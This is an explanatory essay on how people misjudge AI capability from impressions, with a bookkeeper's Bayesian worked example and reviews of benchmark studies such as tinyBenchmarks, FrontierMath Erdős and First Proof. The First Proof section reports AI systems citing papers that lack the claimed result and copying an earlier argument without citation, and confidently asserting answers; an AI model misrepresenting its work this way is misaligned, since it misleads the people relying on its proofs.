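With enough earlier results, researchers can estimate a model's score on a large test from a small set of chosen questions. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used the published answers of three quarters of a set of 395 language models to estimate the properties of each of the about 14,000 questions in MMLU. They sorted the questions into 100 groups with similar properties, picked one from each, and weighted it by the size of its group. For a new model, they combined its results on those 100 questions with a formula's predictions for the rest.

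The estimates were, on average, within about two percentage points of the full score. When Maia Polo and colleagues tested 99 randomly chosen models, the error was at most four points for all but one very weak model. By comparison, if 100 questions were drawn completely at random, the estimate for a model that scores 70% on the full test would typically be off by nearly four points. The method also worked on models newer than those used to choose the questions.

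The method could fail on a model that gets easy questions wrong and difficult ones right, or after a rapid jump in ability, so Maia Polo and colleagues recommend updating the chosen questions regularly. All their models date from January 2024 or earlier. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points to the same weakness. It adds a term to the formula because models can differ systematically in which questions they do relatively well on, which a single ability score can't express. The 100 questions work well only because hundreds of other models had already answered all 14,000. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) relaxes that requirement by using earlier models that answered only some of the questions, and not the same ones. Nobody has such a record for the bookkeeper's receipts, so a hundred of her own favourite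 tasks would be less reliable.

### Trying other priors

The bookkeeper's corrected estimate of 31% is so close to her break-even point that a different prior might easily change her decision. Bowyer and colleagues avoid this problem by using uniform priors throughout, partly because people often see personal priors as arbitrary. A uniform prior makes sense when reporting a test to strangers, but using one for a private forecast would mean ignoring what she already knows. With 2.9 effective tries, it would give her an estimate of 62%, mostly because of two folders.

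She can instead repeat the calculation with a sceptic's prior and an enthusiast's prior, each given the weight of ten tries. The last column shows the result if she then runs the model once on each of ten new folders, from ten different clients, and six pass.

| Prior | Mean before | After ten runs on two folders | After ten new folders as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 24% | 39% |
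| Bookkeeper, Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 31% | 44% |
| Enthusiast, Beta(6, 4) | 60% | 62% | 61% |

After the first ten runs, the enthusiast would start using the model and the other two would not. Their disagreement comes from their priors, so it makes sense for her to test more folders before changing how she works. After ten new folders, all three estimates are above one third, so they would all use the model and check every sheet, though they still disagree about how good it is.

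She should also vary the correlation. As it rises from 0.30 to 0.77, the range Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA, her estimate after the first ten runs falls from 36% to 30%, which is enough to reverse the decision. When she includes the new folders, the estimate stays between 43% and 46%.

The weight of the prior matters as much as its mean. Somebody who starts from Beta(8, 32) also expects 20%, but holds that view four times as firmly. After all twenty runs, their estimate is 30%, and they would still do the receipts by hand. If the bookkeeper thinks that person might be right, she could try another ten folders. This would add at most 100 minutes of checking, and she has to get through the folders anyway.

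## Why people over-update and under-update on what they see

The bookkeeper calculated her estimate from a count of passes. Most people who try a new model form an impression instead, and an impression can move a forecast too far (over-updating) or not far enough (under-updating). Psychologists have found both errors, sometimes in tasks that look alike, and researchers have since looked for them in people's judgments of AI systems.

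### Vivid examples

An old explanation for over-updating is that people give too much weight to information that is concrete, emotional and easy to picture. *Beyond the Obvious* calls this the "vividness effect" and cites several supporting experiments. A video of a model building a playable game would be more vivid than a table of test scores.

The evidence that vivid information generally persuades people more than dull information is weak. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the research in 1982 and found little support for the idea. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, report that experiments often found no effect on people's attitudes, and that vividness sometimes made a judgment more favourable and sometimes less. As late as 2016, Blondé and Girandola titled their meta-analysis *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*.

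There is somewhat better evidence that people remember vivid information more easily. If so, a spectacular output will mislead forecasters most when they estimate a pass rate from memory instead of counting their saved answers. But the research was about attitudes and persuasion, so it supports counting only indirectly.

### Strength and weight

A spectacular demonstration is usually both vivid and extreme, and there is better evidence that extremeness misleads people than that vividness does. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992, reissued in 2012), Griffin and Tversky distinguish the *strength* of evidence from its *weight*. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, such as the share of attempts that succeeded or the warmth of a letter of recommendation. Weight is how reliable it is, which depends on factors such as the number of attempts or the letter writer's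 credibility. They argue that people focus too much on strength and too little on weight.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a model passes a task either 60% or 40% of the time, with both rates equally likely. Each pass multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5, so her update depends only on how many more passes than failures she sees. Three passes in three tries and ten passes in 17 tries both raise her probability for the higher rate from 50% to 77%, while 55 passes in 100 tries raise it to 98%. Yet three out of three probably looks the most impressive of these results, and 55 out of 100 the least.

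Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, summarises experiments in which people overestimated the probability of a hypothesis when a small sample gave an extreme proportion, and underestimated it when a large sample gave a moderate one. People showed a similar pattern when predicting behaviour in a series of prisoner's dilemma games, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. They were overconfident when predicting the behaviour of someone they had met briefly, but slightly underconfident when predicting their own, though they had far more evidence about themselves.

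This could reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards found that people were *conservative*, meaning they changed their probabilities less than Bayes' rule required. In 1971, Tversky and Kahneman found that researchers were far too confident that repeating an experiment would give the same result. Tversky points out that Edwards typically showed people large samples of moderate strength, while the overconfident researchers were judging fairly strong effects from small samples.

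People are therefore most likely to over-update after seeing one brilliant or absurd output. They are most likely to under-update when a large test shows a modest gain. If a model scores 70% on 2,000 questions and its successor scores 75%, the gap is about three and a half standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance, but nobody makes a video about it. (Experts have underestimated AI progress too, though not necessarily for this reason.)

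The natural remedy is to write down the number of tries and calculate the likelihood ratio, which gives strength and weight the influence they should have. The case for this remedy is mathematical, because the experiments Tversky describes measured the error but did not try to remove it. The error could also matter outside questionnaires. Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, showed that the strength and weight of information affected confidence, prices and wealth in laboratory markets.

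### Hard for people, hard for AI

A forecaster who counts every try can still misjudge how much each result should matter. In the bookkeeper's table of folders, failing an easy folder was strong evidence that the model was weak, and passing a hard one was strong evidence that it was strong. This only works if "easy" and "hard" mean easy and hard for the model. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people use their sense of what is hard for humans instead, which they call *human projection*. They write it as

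perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty,

where λ is 0 for someone who does not project at all and 1 for someone who projects fully.

The bookkeeper rated the clean supermarket receipts as very easy, with a difficulty of −4. Suppose their narrow type makes them harder for the model, and their real difficulty for it is 0. If she projects fully, she will treat a failure as favouring "weak" over "strong" by 7.1 to 1, when the correct ratio is 2.7 to 1. With λ at one half, she would use 5.7 to 1, still about twice the correct ratio.

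To see whether people do this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from TIMSS, an international school test. Adults recruited online got 67% right, and the researchers measured each problem's human difficulty by the share of these adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 tried each problem once and got 82% right. It missed roughly one problem in five, regardless of human difficulty.

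Next, 222 people predicted whether a randomly chosen person had answered these problems correctly, and a separate group of 911 predicted whether ChatGPT had. Neither group knew about the other or was told how hard the problems were for humans. Predictions for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, so people expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Predictions for humans fell more steeply, from about 85% to 30%. People were also overconfident about ChatGPT, since 43% of their predictions were exactly 100%. Under log loss, a 100% prediction gets an infinite penalty if the answer turns out to be wrong.

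The gentler slope for ChatGPT could reflect partial projection, or full projection by people who thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux compared the predictions about ChatGPT with those from the tenth of the human-prediction group who were most optimistic about other people. The two sets of predictions had almost the same slope and level, which favours full projection.

The next part of the experiment tested updating, with 231 people judging a human and 809 judging ChatGPT. Each person predicted the result on one hard problem, saw the result on a different problem, and predicted again. When ChatGPT succeeded, predictions rose by an extra 0.16 percentage points for each point harder the solved problem was for people. When it failed, predictions fell by an extra 0.08 points for each point easier the problem was for people. At those rates, a success on one of the hard problems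 raised predictions by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

The figure for successes may overstate projection. As Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge, everyone was predicting performance on a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem may have seemed more relevant simply because the two problems were alike.

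It was also reasonable for people to rely on human difficulty, since they had no information about which tasks were hard for ChatGPT. Human difficulty is sometimes a good guide. METR's time horizon, for example, is useful because AI systems tend to fail more often on tasks that take human experts longer. But the mathematics results show that human difficulty can be useless as a guide, at least for one old model on one kind of problem. This is another reason for forecasters to judge difficulty by how earlier models did on the same tasks, when they can, though Dreyfuss and Raux did not test this correction.

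### Presenting the AI as a black box

Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically why repeated experience may not teach people where an AI does well. Suppose a manager projects fully, judging an AI as she would a person, and sees it beat people at hard problems. She concludes that it has more ability than people, so it must beat them at easy problems too, and she gives it all the problems. If it does worse than people on them, she concludes that it has less ability and stops using it. She can then stay wrong indefinitely, because she no longer sees any results that could change her mind. The same can happen to a forecaster who gives up on a model after a bad first hour.

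An experiment tested whether making the AI look less human weakens this habit. Participants gave each of 60 problems to either a person or an AI, then saw whether the answer was right. Half the problems were easy for people, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for people, who solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of both kinds, so the best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

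For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo, and appeared to type out its answers. For another 58, it was a "black box" with no human features. At the end, everyone chose who would handle ten more problems of each kind. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI all of them, compared with 15% in the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best plan, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

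The experimental evidence for this correction is mixed. Dreyfuss and Raux first ran the experiment with 150 people in the Morgan group and 159 in the black-box group. As in the later experiment, fewer people in the black-box group over-adopted the AI, but they were no more likely to choose the best plan. Many participants seemed to have misjudged which problems people found hard, so Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the later experiment. The later improvement in choices may therefore depend on telling participants which problems people find hard, as well as on removing the AI's human features. The black-box presentation also lowered expectations of the AI overall, though the difference in over-adoption remained after Dreyfuss and Raux allowed for this.

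Over-adoption did not lower scores much here, and it lowered them much less than refusing to use the AI would have. On the final 20 problems, the best plan would average 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 for using the AI on everything and 10.1 for using people on everything.

A forecaster could imitate the black-box group by writing "the system" in her notes instead of the product's name. She should probably also keep a separate tally for each kind of task, so that good results on one kind do not raise her estimate for another. The experiment tested the change in presentation but not the separate tallies.

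### Failures that no person would make

People may also over-update when a model fails in a strange way. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey picks each reply from a collection of answers that humans have checked, so its replies are sound but sometimes address a different question. Asked which car seat to buy, it might explain where to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither reply helps the parent, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

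Dreyfuss and Raux searched real conversations for pairs of failures like these. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question that way. The ratings left five pairs in which both answers were about equally useless but one misunderstanding was much more reasonable than the other.

They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two failures. Of these parents, 451 saw reasonable failures and 454 saw unreasonable ones. Both groups lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy, but the drop was 80% larger after unreasonable failures, and the drop in trust was 75% larger. When offered a link to either Dewey or parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen reasonable failures chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group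 (about 15 people) asked Dewey a question, compared with 1.3% of the second (about six). Because so few people did so, the difference in later use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

Dreyfuss and Raux regard the extra drop as a mistake, because Dewey was accurate overall and doesn't group similar questions the way a person does. Their view is convincing if the parent wants to know how often Dewey will help her, since each useless answer then counts as one failure, however odd it is. But she may also care about what happens when Dewey fails, which depends on the kind of failure. An absurd answer can be safer than a plausible wrong one, because a parent who asks how to install a car seat won't follow advice about baby food.

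People can correct for this by recording whether an answer failed before they record how strange it was. No group in the parenting experiment tried this, so the experiment does not show whether it would have kept the parents' estimates from falling too far.

### From one answer to the next question

After seeing a model answer one question, people also have to decide what its answer implies about other questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people do this the *human generalization function*. They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

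For most pairs of questions drawn at random, people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used its predictions to choose more of those pairs for the survey. They then applied BERT to 10,000 random pairs, and its average predicted probability of a change was 0.46 when the model being judged had answered the earlier question wrongly and 0.32 when it had answered correctly. These probabilities do not measure how large the changes would be.

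It may be sensible to react more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Someone who starts from a Beta(8, 2) prior, with a mean of 80%, should raise her estimate by 1.8 percentage points after a right answer and lower it by 7.3 points after a wrong one. Many people would not bother to report a change of 1.8 points, so the probabilities do not establish that people over-update on failures.

A mismatch between a model's abilities and people's expectations can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the more capable model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all of mathematics, including the single-variable questions it always gets wrong. The arithmetic model makes no mistakes if the user trusts it only with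 arithmetic.

To see how well real models match people's expectations, they scored eight of them. If b is the probability that people give to a correct answer, a right answer earns b, and a wrong answer earns α × (1 − b). They then divide the total by the highest possible score. The value of α depends on how sure a person would have to be before using the model. At a threshold of 50%, α is 1, so right and wrong answers count equally. At 99%, α is 99, so wrong answers dominate. These are the scores for four of the models:

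| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold and lowest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

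The scores at 99% are weak support for that conclusion, because they range only from 0.379 to 0.392 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. Wrong answers have nearly all the weight, so each score is roughly the average doubt people would have had about the questions the model got wrong. On such questions, they would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of a right answer and Alpaca, a much weaker model, about 61%. More strikingly, people would have been too confident about the wrong answers of every model.

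Nobody asked people about these particular answers, so the beliefs are estimates from BERT's model of the survey responses. Each is an estimate of what a person would believe after seeing a single earlier answer. The AI systems are also old, and people may since have learned more about where such systems fail.

Survey respondents sometimes generalized wrongly even between questions that looked almost the same. Llama-2 correctly tracked players who swapped positions in a football match, which made respondents more confident that it would answer another question of the same type correctly, but it got that one wrong. People can guard against this by trying several examples of the second task before assuming that success at the first carries over. Vafa and colleagues suggest interfaces that show people where a model performs well, but leave testing them to future research.

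### Expecting one general ability

People seem to expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together more than a person's do. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the people on each topic.

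Without feedback, participants expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Other participants saw the true scores after every set, and their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets and then changed slowly. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

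Feedback did not fully correct participants' estimates for individual topics either. They noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, but their estimates stayed too close to its overall average. They also believed that its scores on different topics were much more strongly correlated than a person's, although the actual correlations were similar. This resembles Edwards's conservatism, since participants had a lot of evidence but updated too little on it.

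The correction in this experiment was feedback, which helped but was not enough. Kelly and colleagues suggest, but did not test, telling people more about an AI's strengths and weaknesses before they work with it. A forecaster has an advantage over their participants because she can record scores by topic and average each topic separately instead of relying on a general impression. The participants were online workers answering trivia questions, and the AI systems were much weaker than current ones, so the size of the error may be different today.

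Experience may not help much with predicting a model's preferences. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) asked people to make a series of economic decisions, such as how much risk to take or how much money to share, and after each one to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. On every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Participants also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose what they had chosen.

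Participants who had used generative AI more did not make better predictions, and they projected their own choices onto the AI about as much as the others did. This is evidence against relying on ordinary use to correct that projection. But He and colleagues compared people who already differed in experience, so they did not test whether training would help. Someone forecasting how an AI agent will spend her money should therefore look at a record of its choices in similar cases before asking what she would do in its place.

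The experiments on people's expectations used GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, or systems at least as old. Newer models may match people's expectations better or worse. But He and colleagues think people will keep projecting their own choices even if models improve, because people with different preferences will make different predictions about the same answer.

### Feeling faster

People can also misjudge how much a model helps them, even after many hours of using it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) summarises a randomized trial that METR ran with experienced open-source developers in 2025. The developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster, and afterwards they still believed the tools had saved them time. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

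The 19% figure applies to those developers and the tools they had then. Coding tools have improved a lot since, so it is poor evidence that current tools slow people down. The trial is better evidence that people can use a tool on real work and still misjudge whether it helps. Having a model write the first draft may feel quick even if checking and correcting the draft takes longer than writing it would have.

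Qi and Wang use a mathematical model to study how such errors could affect the work of someone with limited time, who decides how much effort to put into each project. When AI improves, she can sensibly put less effort into each project and finish more of them. If she overestimates the AI, she cuts her effort too far, and over some range a better AI can make her total results worse. If she underestimates it, better AI still improves her results, but more slowly, because she puts more effort than necessary into each project. Qi and Wang recommend correcting workers' beliefs about what the AI can do. Their evidence that this helps comes from the model, not from tests on real workers.

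People can correct a forecast about time saved by assigning tasks at random and timing them, as METR did. The trial shows that this can reveal errors in people's own sense of their speed. The bookkeeper could toss a coin for each of her next 20 folders to decide whether to use AI, and time the work from opening the folder to having a correct sheet. If she did ten folders each way and the times had a standard deviation of 8 minutes, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 3.6 minutes. She could then detect a saving of ten minutes per folder, but not one of three.

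She should expect to save about three minutes per folder. At her latest estimate of 44%, using the model takes an average of 10 + 30 × 0.56 = 26.8 minutes, compared with 30 by hand. She would need about 100 folders, or more than three months of work, before a saving that small reached two standard errors. She could learn sooner whether the model saves time by timing the checking on a few folders. The calculation assumes that checking takes ten minutes, and if it takes 14, using the model is slower than working by hand.

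## Comparing impressions with systematic evaluation

The bookkeeper's plan to toss a coin for each folder and time the work is a small systematic evaluation if she counts every folder, including the ones that go badly. Researchers publish similar evaluations with many more tasks and several models, so a forecaster can often check her impression of a model against a score.

Each feature of such an evaluation removes a particular error of informal testing:

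| Feature | Error it removes |
|---|---|
| A stated pool of tasks | Drifting towards tasks on which the model has just done something exciting |
| A fixed number of attempts and a fixed budget | Treating a success that took 50 tries, or a very large bill, as if it came easily |
| Scoring set beforehand | Deciding what counts as a pass after reading the answer |
| A baseline, such as an earlier model or a person | Crediting the new model with something that the old one, or a web search, could already do |
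| A report of every result | Publishing or remembering the successes and losing the failures |

These features make a score hard to distort, but not necessarily relevant. The bookkeeper would learn little about how well an AI handles receipts from even a flawless test of school mathematics. She has to ask what a score measures and how carefully it was measured. Both questions have come up repeatedly in arguments about whether AI can do research mathematics.

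### AI and the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began cataloguing them on a website in 2023. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the catalogue contains 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved.

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University asked ChatGPT about a problem that looked too easy to be open, and it pointed him to an existing solution. By February 2026, AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Most of that help was literature search, though in at least two cases a language model had built an original, valid proof with little human input. The count of 100 was therefore good evidence that AI could find forgotten papers, but not that it could find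 new proofs.

The announcements also left out the failures. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) pointed out that people have little reason to report that an AI tool made no progress on an open problem, and that such reports would spread less widely than news of a success. He recommended a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven recorded both good and bad results from leading language models. The success rate it showed on Erdős problems was only one or two percent. With more than 600 problems open, that still meant an impressive number of solutions, about six to twelve, though Tao noted that they were overwhelmingly among the easiest problems. Anyone who read about those solutions one at a time, without hearing about the other attempts, could easily have thought the tools were much more reliable than they were.

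The exact rate depends on what counts as a success. The database, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, has separate labels for partial answers, plausible but unverified answers, answers that reproduce a known result, and technicalities, which formally address the statement but not the problem Erdős intended.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported both the database's low success rate and a new proof of problem 281 that Tao called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. These facts are compatible because a model that seldom succeeds can still produce a real proof.

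The database's 1–2% is a share of attempts, but it is easy to confuse with a similar estimate for the share of problems. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao estimates that one or two percent of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the tools of the time to solve with minimal human help. If a tool could solve 2% of the problems but succeeded on those only half the time, one attempt at every problem would give a success rate of 1%. Repeated attempts would bring the share of problems solved closer to 2%.

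Tao warned that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. A problem might have stayed open for 50 years because many experts failed to solve it, or because nobody seriously tried. More than once, AI "solved" a problem thought to be open, and someone then found that the solution had already been published.

The achievements grew during 2026, but reports often still omitted the number of failed attempts. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether the ten results came from 20 attempted problems or 1,000.

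Later that month Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complained that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability came from outside controlled conditions. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists four faults drawn from his complaint and adds a fifth. Announcements leave out failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. They often omit the number of attempts or the computing cost. They don't make clear how much mathematicians guided the system. Readers often can't tell how much of a solution was already in the literature. The fifth fault, which Adamczewski and Bloom added, is that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

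### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. He and Bloom designed their benchmark, also called FrontierMath Erdős, to avoid these faults. Bloom chose the 68 open problems that seemed to him the most interesting and difficult. He judged that a human who solved any one of them would have a paper for a high-level journal. (Strictly, there are 68 conjectures from 65 problems, because two of the problems have several parts.)

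A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no human help. It has to write a proof or a disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check each step. It works offline but can use a large collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022. As of August 2026, nobody had published a solution to any of the 68 problems, so a model trained before then could not have memorised one.

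In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom did not count one of Astra's results because it exceeded the fixed $300 budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated its spending using the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. The excluded result from that run was a disproof of problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". It cost $405 at Astra's actual prices.

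They were right to leave it out of a comparison between models at the same price, but a forecaster who wants to know whether AI can solve famous open problems should count it. The correction also leaves a small doubt about the other 65 failures, because Astra might have worked differently if its budget display had been accurate. When it had actually spent $300, the display showed about $140 left.

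Astra solved two of the 68 problems, which is too few to estimate its success rate precisely. If the problems were a random sample from a larger set of similar ones, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate would run from about 1% to 10%. The result also doesn't establish that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved none. If the models were equally good and exactly two problems were each solved by only one of them, there would be a one in four chance that Astra solved both.

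Epoch AI's further attempts make the comparison much clearer. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, and each attempt cost less than $300. These problems were singled out because of one benchmark attempt on each, and excluding those two attempts leaves five successes in five on problem 74 and three in three on problem 126. With a uniform prior, Astra's chance of failing the next attempt is one in seven on problem 74 and one in five on problem 126. A model as good as Astra would fail both about one time in 35, and each of the other four models failed both. This calculation is rough because Epoch AI varied the agent setup between attempts.

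Across all its attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. The three additional ones were problem 1, which it solved in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571, each solved in one of three. Epoch AI also reported 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, between two and five for each, that produced no solutions. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run, partly because some of the money went on solving the same problems again.

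Other people have since solved more of them. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

| Figure | Who tried | Attempts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2% (January 2026) | Leading language models of the time | Those recorded in the database | How often an attempt at an Erdős problem of any difficulty succeeded |
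| 2 of 68 (September) | GPT-6 Astra | One per problem, at most $300 | How often one cheap attempt at a hard problem succeeded |
| 5 of 68 (September) | GPT-6 Astra | Up to six per problem, over $220,000 in all | How many hard problems the model could solve at least once |
| 17 of 68 (29 October) | Anybody | Unknown | How many of the hard problems people and AI had solved since August |

Only the 2 of 68 (3%) is a benchmark score. Like any count of problems solved at least once, the 5 of 68 partly depends on how long Epoch AI kept trying. The 17 of 68 can't be used to calculate a success rate for any model, but it is the most useful of the four for forecasting how long such problems will stay open. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August. The 3% was correct for one model, at one price, with every proof written in Lean, but a forecaster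 who read it in September as a general limit on AI would have been badly surprised within two months.

Many of the 17 solutions came from a single release. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This time OpenAI also reported how many problems the model had attempted, which was roughly 4,000 according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). That suggests a success rate of around 9%, though a family of results is not quite equivalent to a solved problem, and OpenAI chose the problems.

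Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI gave the average amount of computing used, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but not the amount used for each problem. In the same article, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat claims about single agents solving problems from one prompt as unverified until others can replicate them. His doubt concerns how the model got the results. Software had checked many of the proofs, and thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* mentions only three withdrawn manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs.

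The 9% and Astra's 3% come from different models, different problems and different rules about what counts as a solution, so the gap between them does not measure progress between September and October.

### First Proof

Open problems make imperfect tests because nobody knows how hard they are or, in a few cases, whether a proof exists. Another group of mathematicians, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), used problems they had already solved but not published. In *First Proof*, they released ten questions from their own research in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted for a short time while anyone could try the questions.

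This first batch had a stated pool of tasks but few of the other features. Anyone could enter, with any system and any amount of human help, and the organisers did not grade the results. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the company's attempts at all ten questions, made with an internal model. Many other people also posted proofs. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto found these mostly bogus but thought a few might be correct. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told *Scientific American* that a model will produce a confident answer about 90% of the time. The secrecy was also imperfect, as someone found a partial proof for one question in an archived copy of a team member's website.

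According to Harvard University, the organisers found some of the first-batch proofs nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work was the AI's own. So they ran the second batch themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams on ten new problems. Each system received the problems once and had 24 hours to return proofs without human help.

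Thirty expert referees graded the 39 proofs. (One system failed to produce a proof because of a technical fault.) The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names. At least two referees read each proof, and the organisers used their reports to rate it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

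Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass, but that is the combined score of four systems and could be well above the score of any one of them. If four systems each solved half the problems independently, they would solve about 94% between them. Here the gap was small. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best system got six or seven right.

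The drop from a score of six or seven out of ten in June to Astra's 3% in September reflects differences between the tests, not a collapse in ability. A First Proof problem has a known proof of at most eight pages, and a system can answer in ordinary mathematical English. Bloom picked problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and an answer counts only if it passes the Lean checker.

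The choice of First Proof problems could bias the score in either direction. The eight-page limit excludes longer and perhaps harder research. But the authors first tried their problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes, and those models solved none of the ten in the final set. The organisers also discarded two candidates after an AI system found that they followed quickly from published work. Seven in ten is therefore a score on short problems that leading models had failed to solve in a quick attempt, and the score on all the problems that come up in a mathematician's work could be higher or lower.

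The referees' comments include details that a count of passes would leave out. AI systems often wrote out the routine steps in great detail but gave little detail on the hardest one, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. A reader who samples a few paragraphs of such a proof will mostly see the good parts. On problem 2, several systems adapted the argument of an earlier paper by the problem's author, in places line by line, without citing it, and three of those proofs solved the problem.

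Other systems were soon tested on the published problems, with different graders. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten. An AI verifier, not a panel of referees, approved nine of those answers, and the tenth was only a partial solution. First Proof also put its human solutions online in June, so a forecaster would need to know whether Ansatz ran before then or could access them. Without that information, the ten out of ten is not comparable with the official results, even though the problems are identical.

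### The case for impressions

Careful procedure does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing, and someone who uses the model for real work may notice the problem before the test's designers do.

SWE-bench Verified, a prominent benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, counts a model's code as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark), had flawed tests that rejected correct code. A programmer who tried a model, read its code and thought the model was better than its score suggested could well have been right.

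OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push scores up. This doesn't reliably offset the effect of the faulty tests. If a task's tests reject most correct code, a model that passes may have remembered the expected answer, so passing can reflect memory more than ability. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer usefully measured coding ability.

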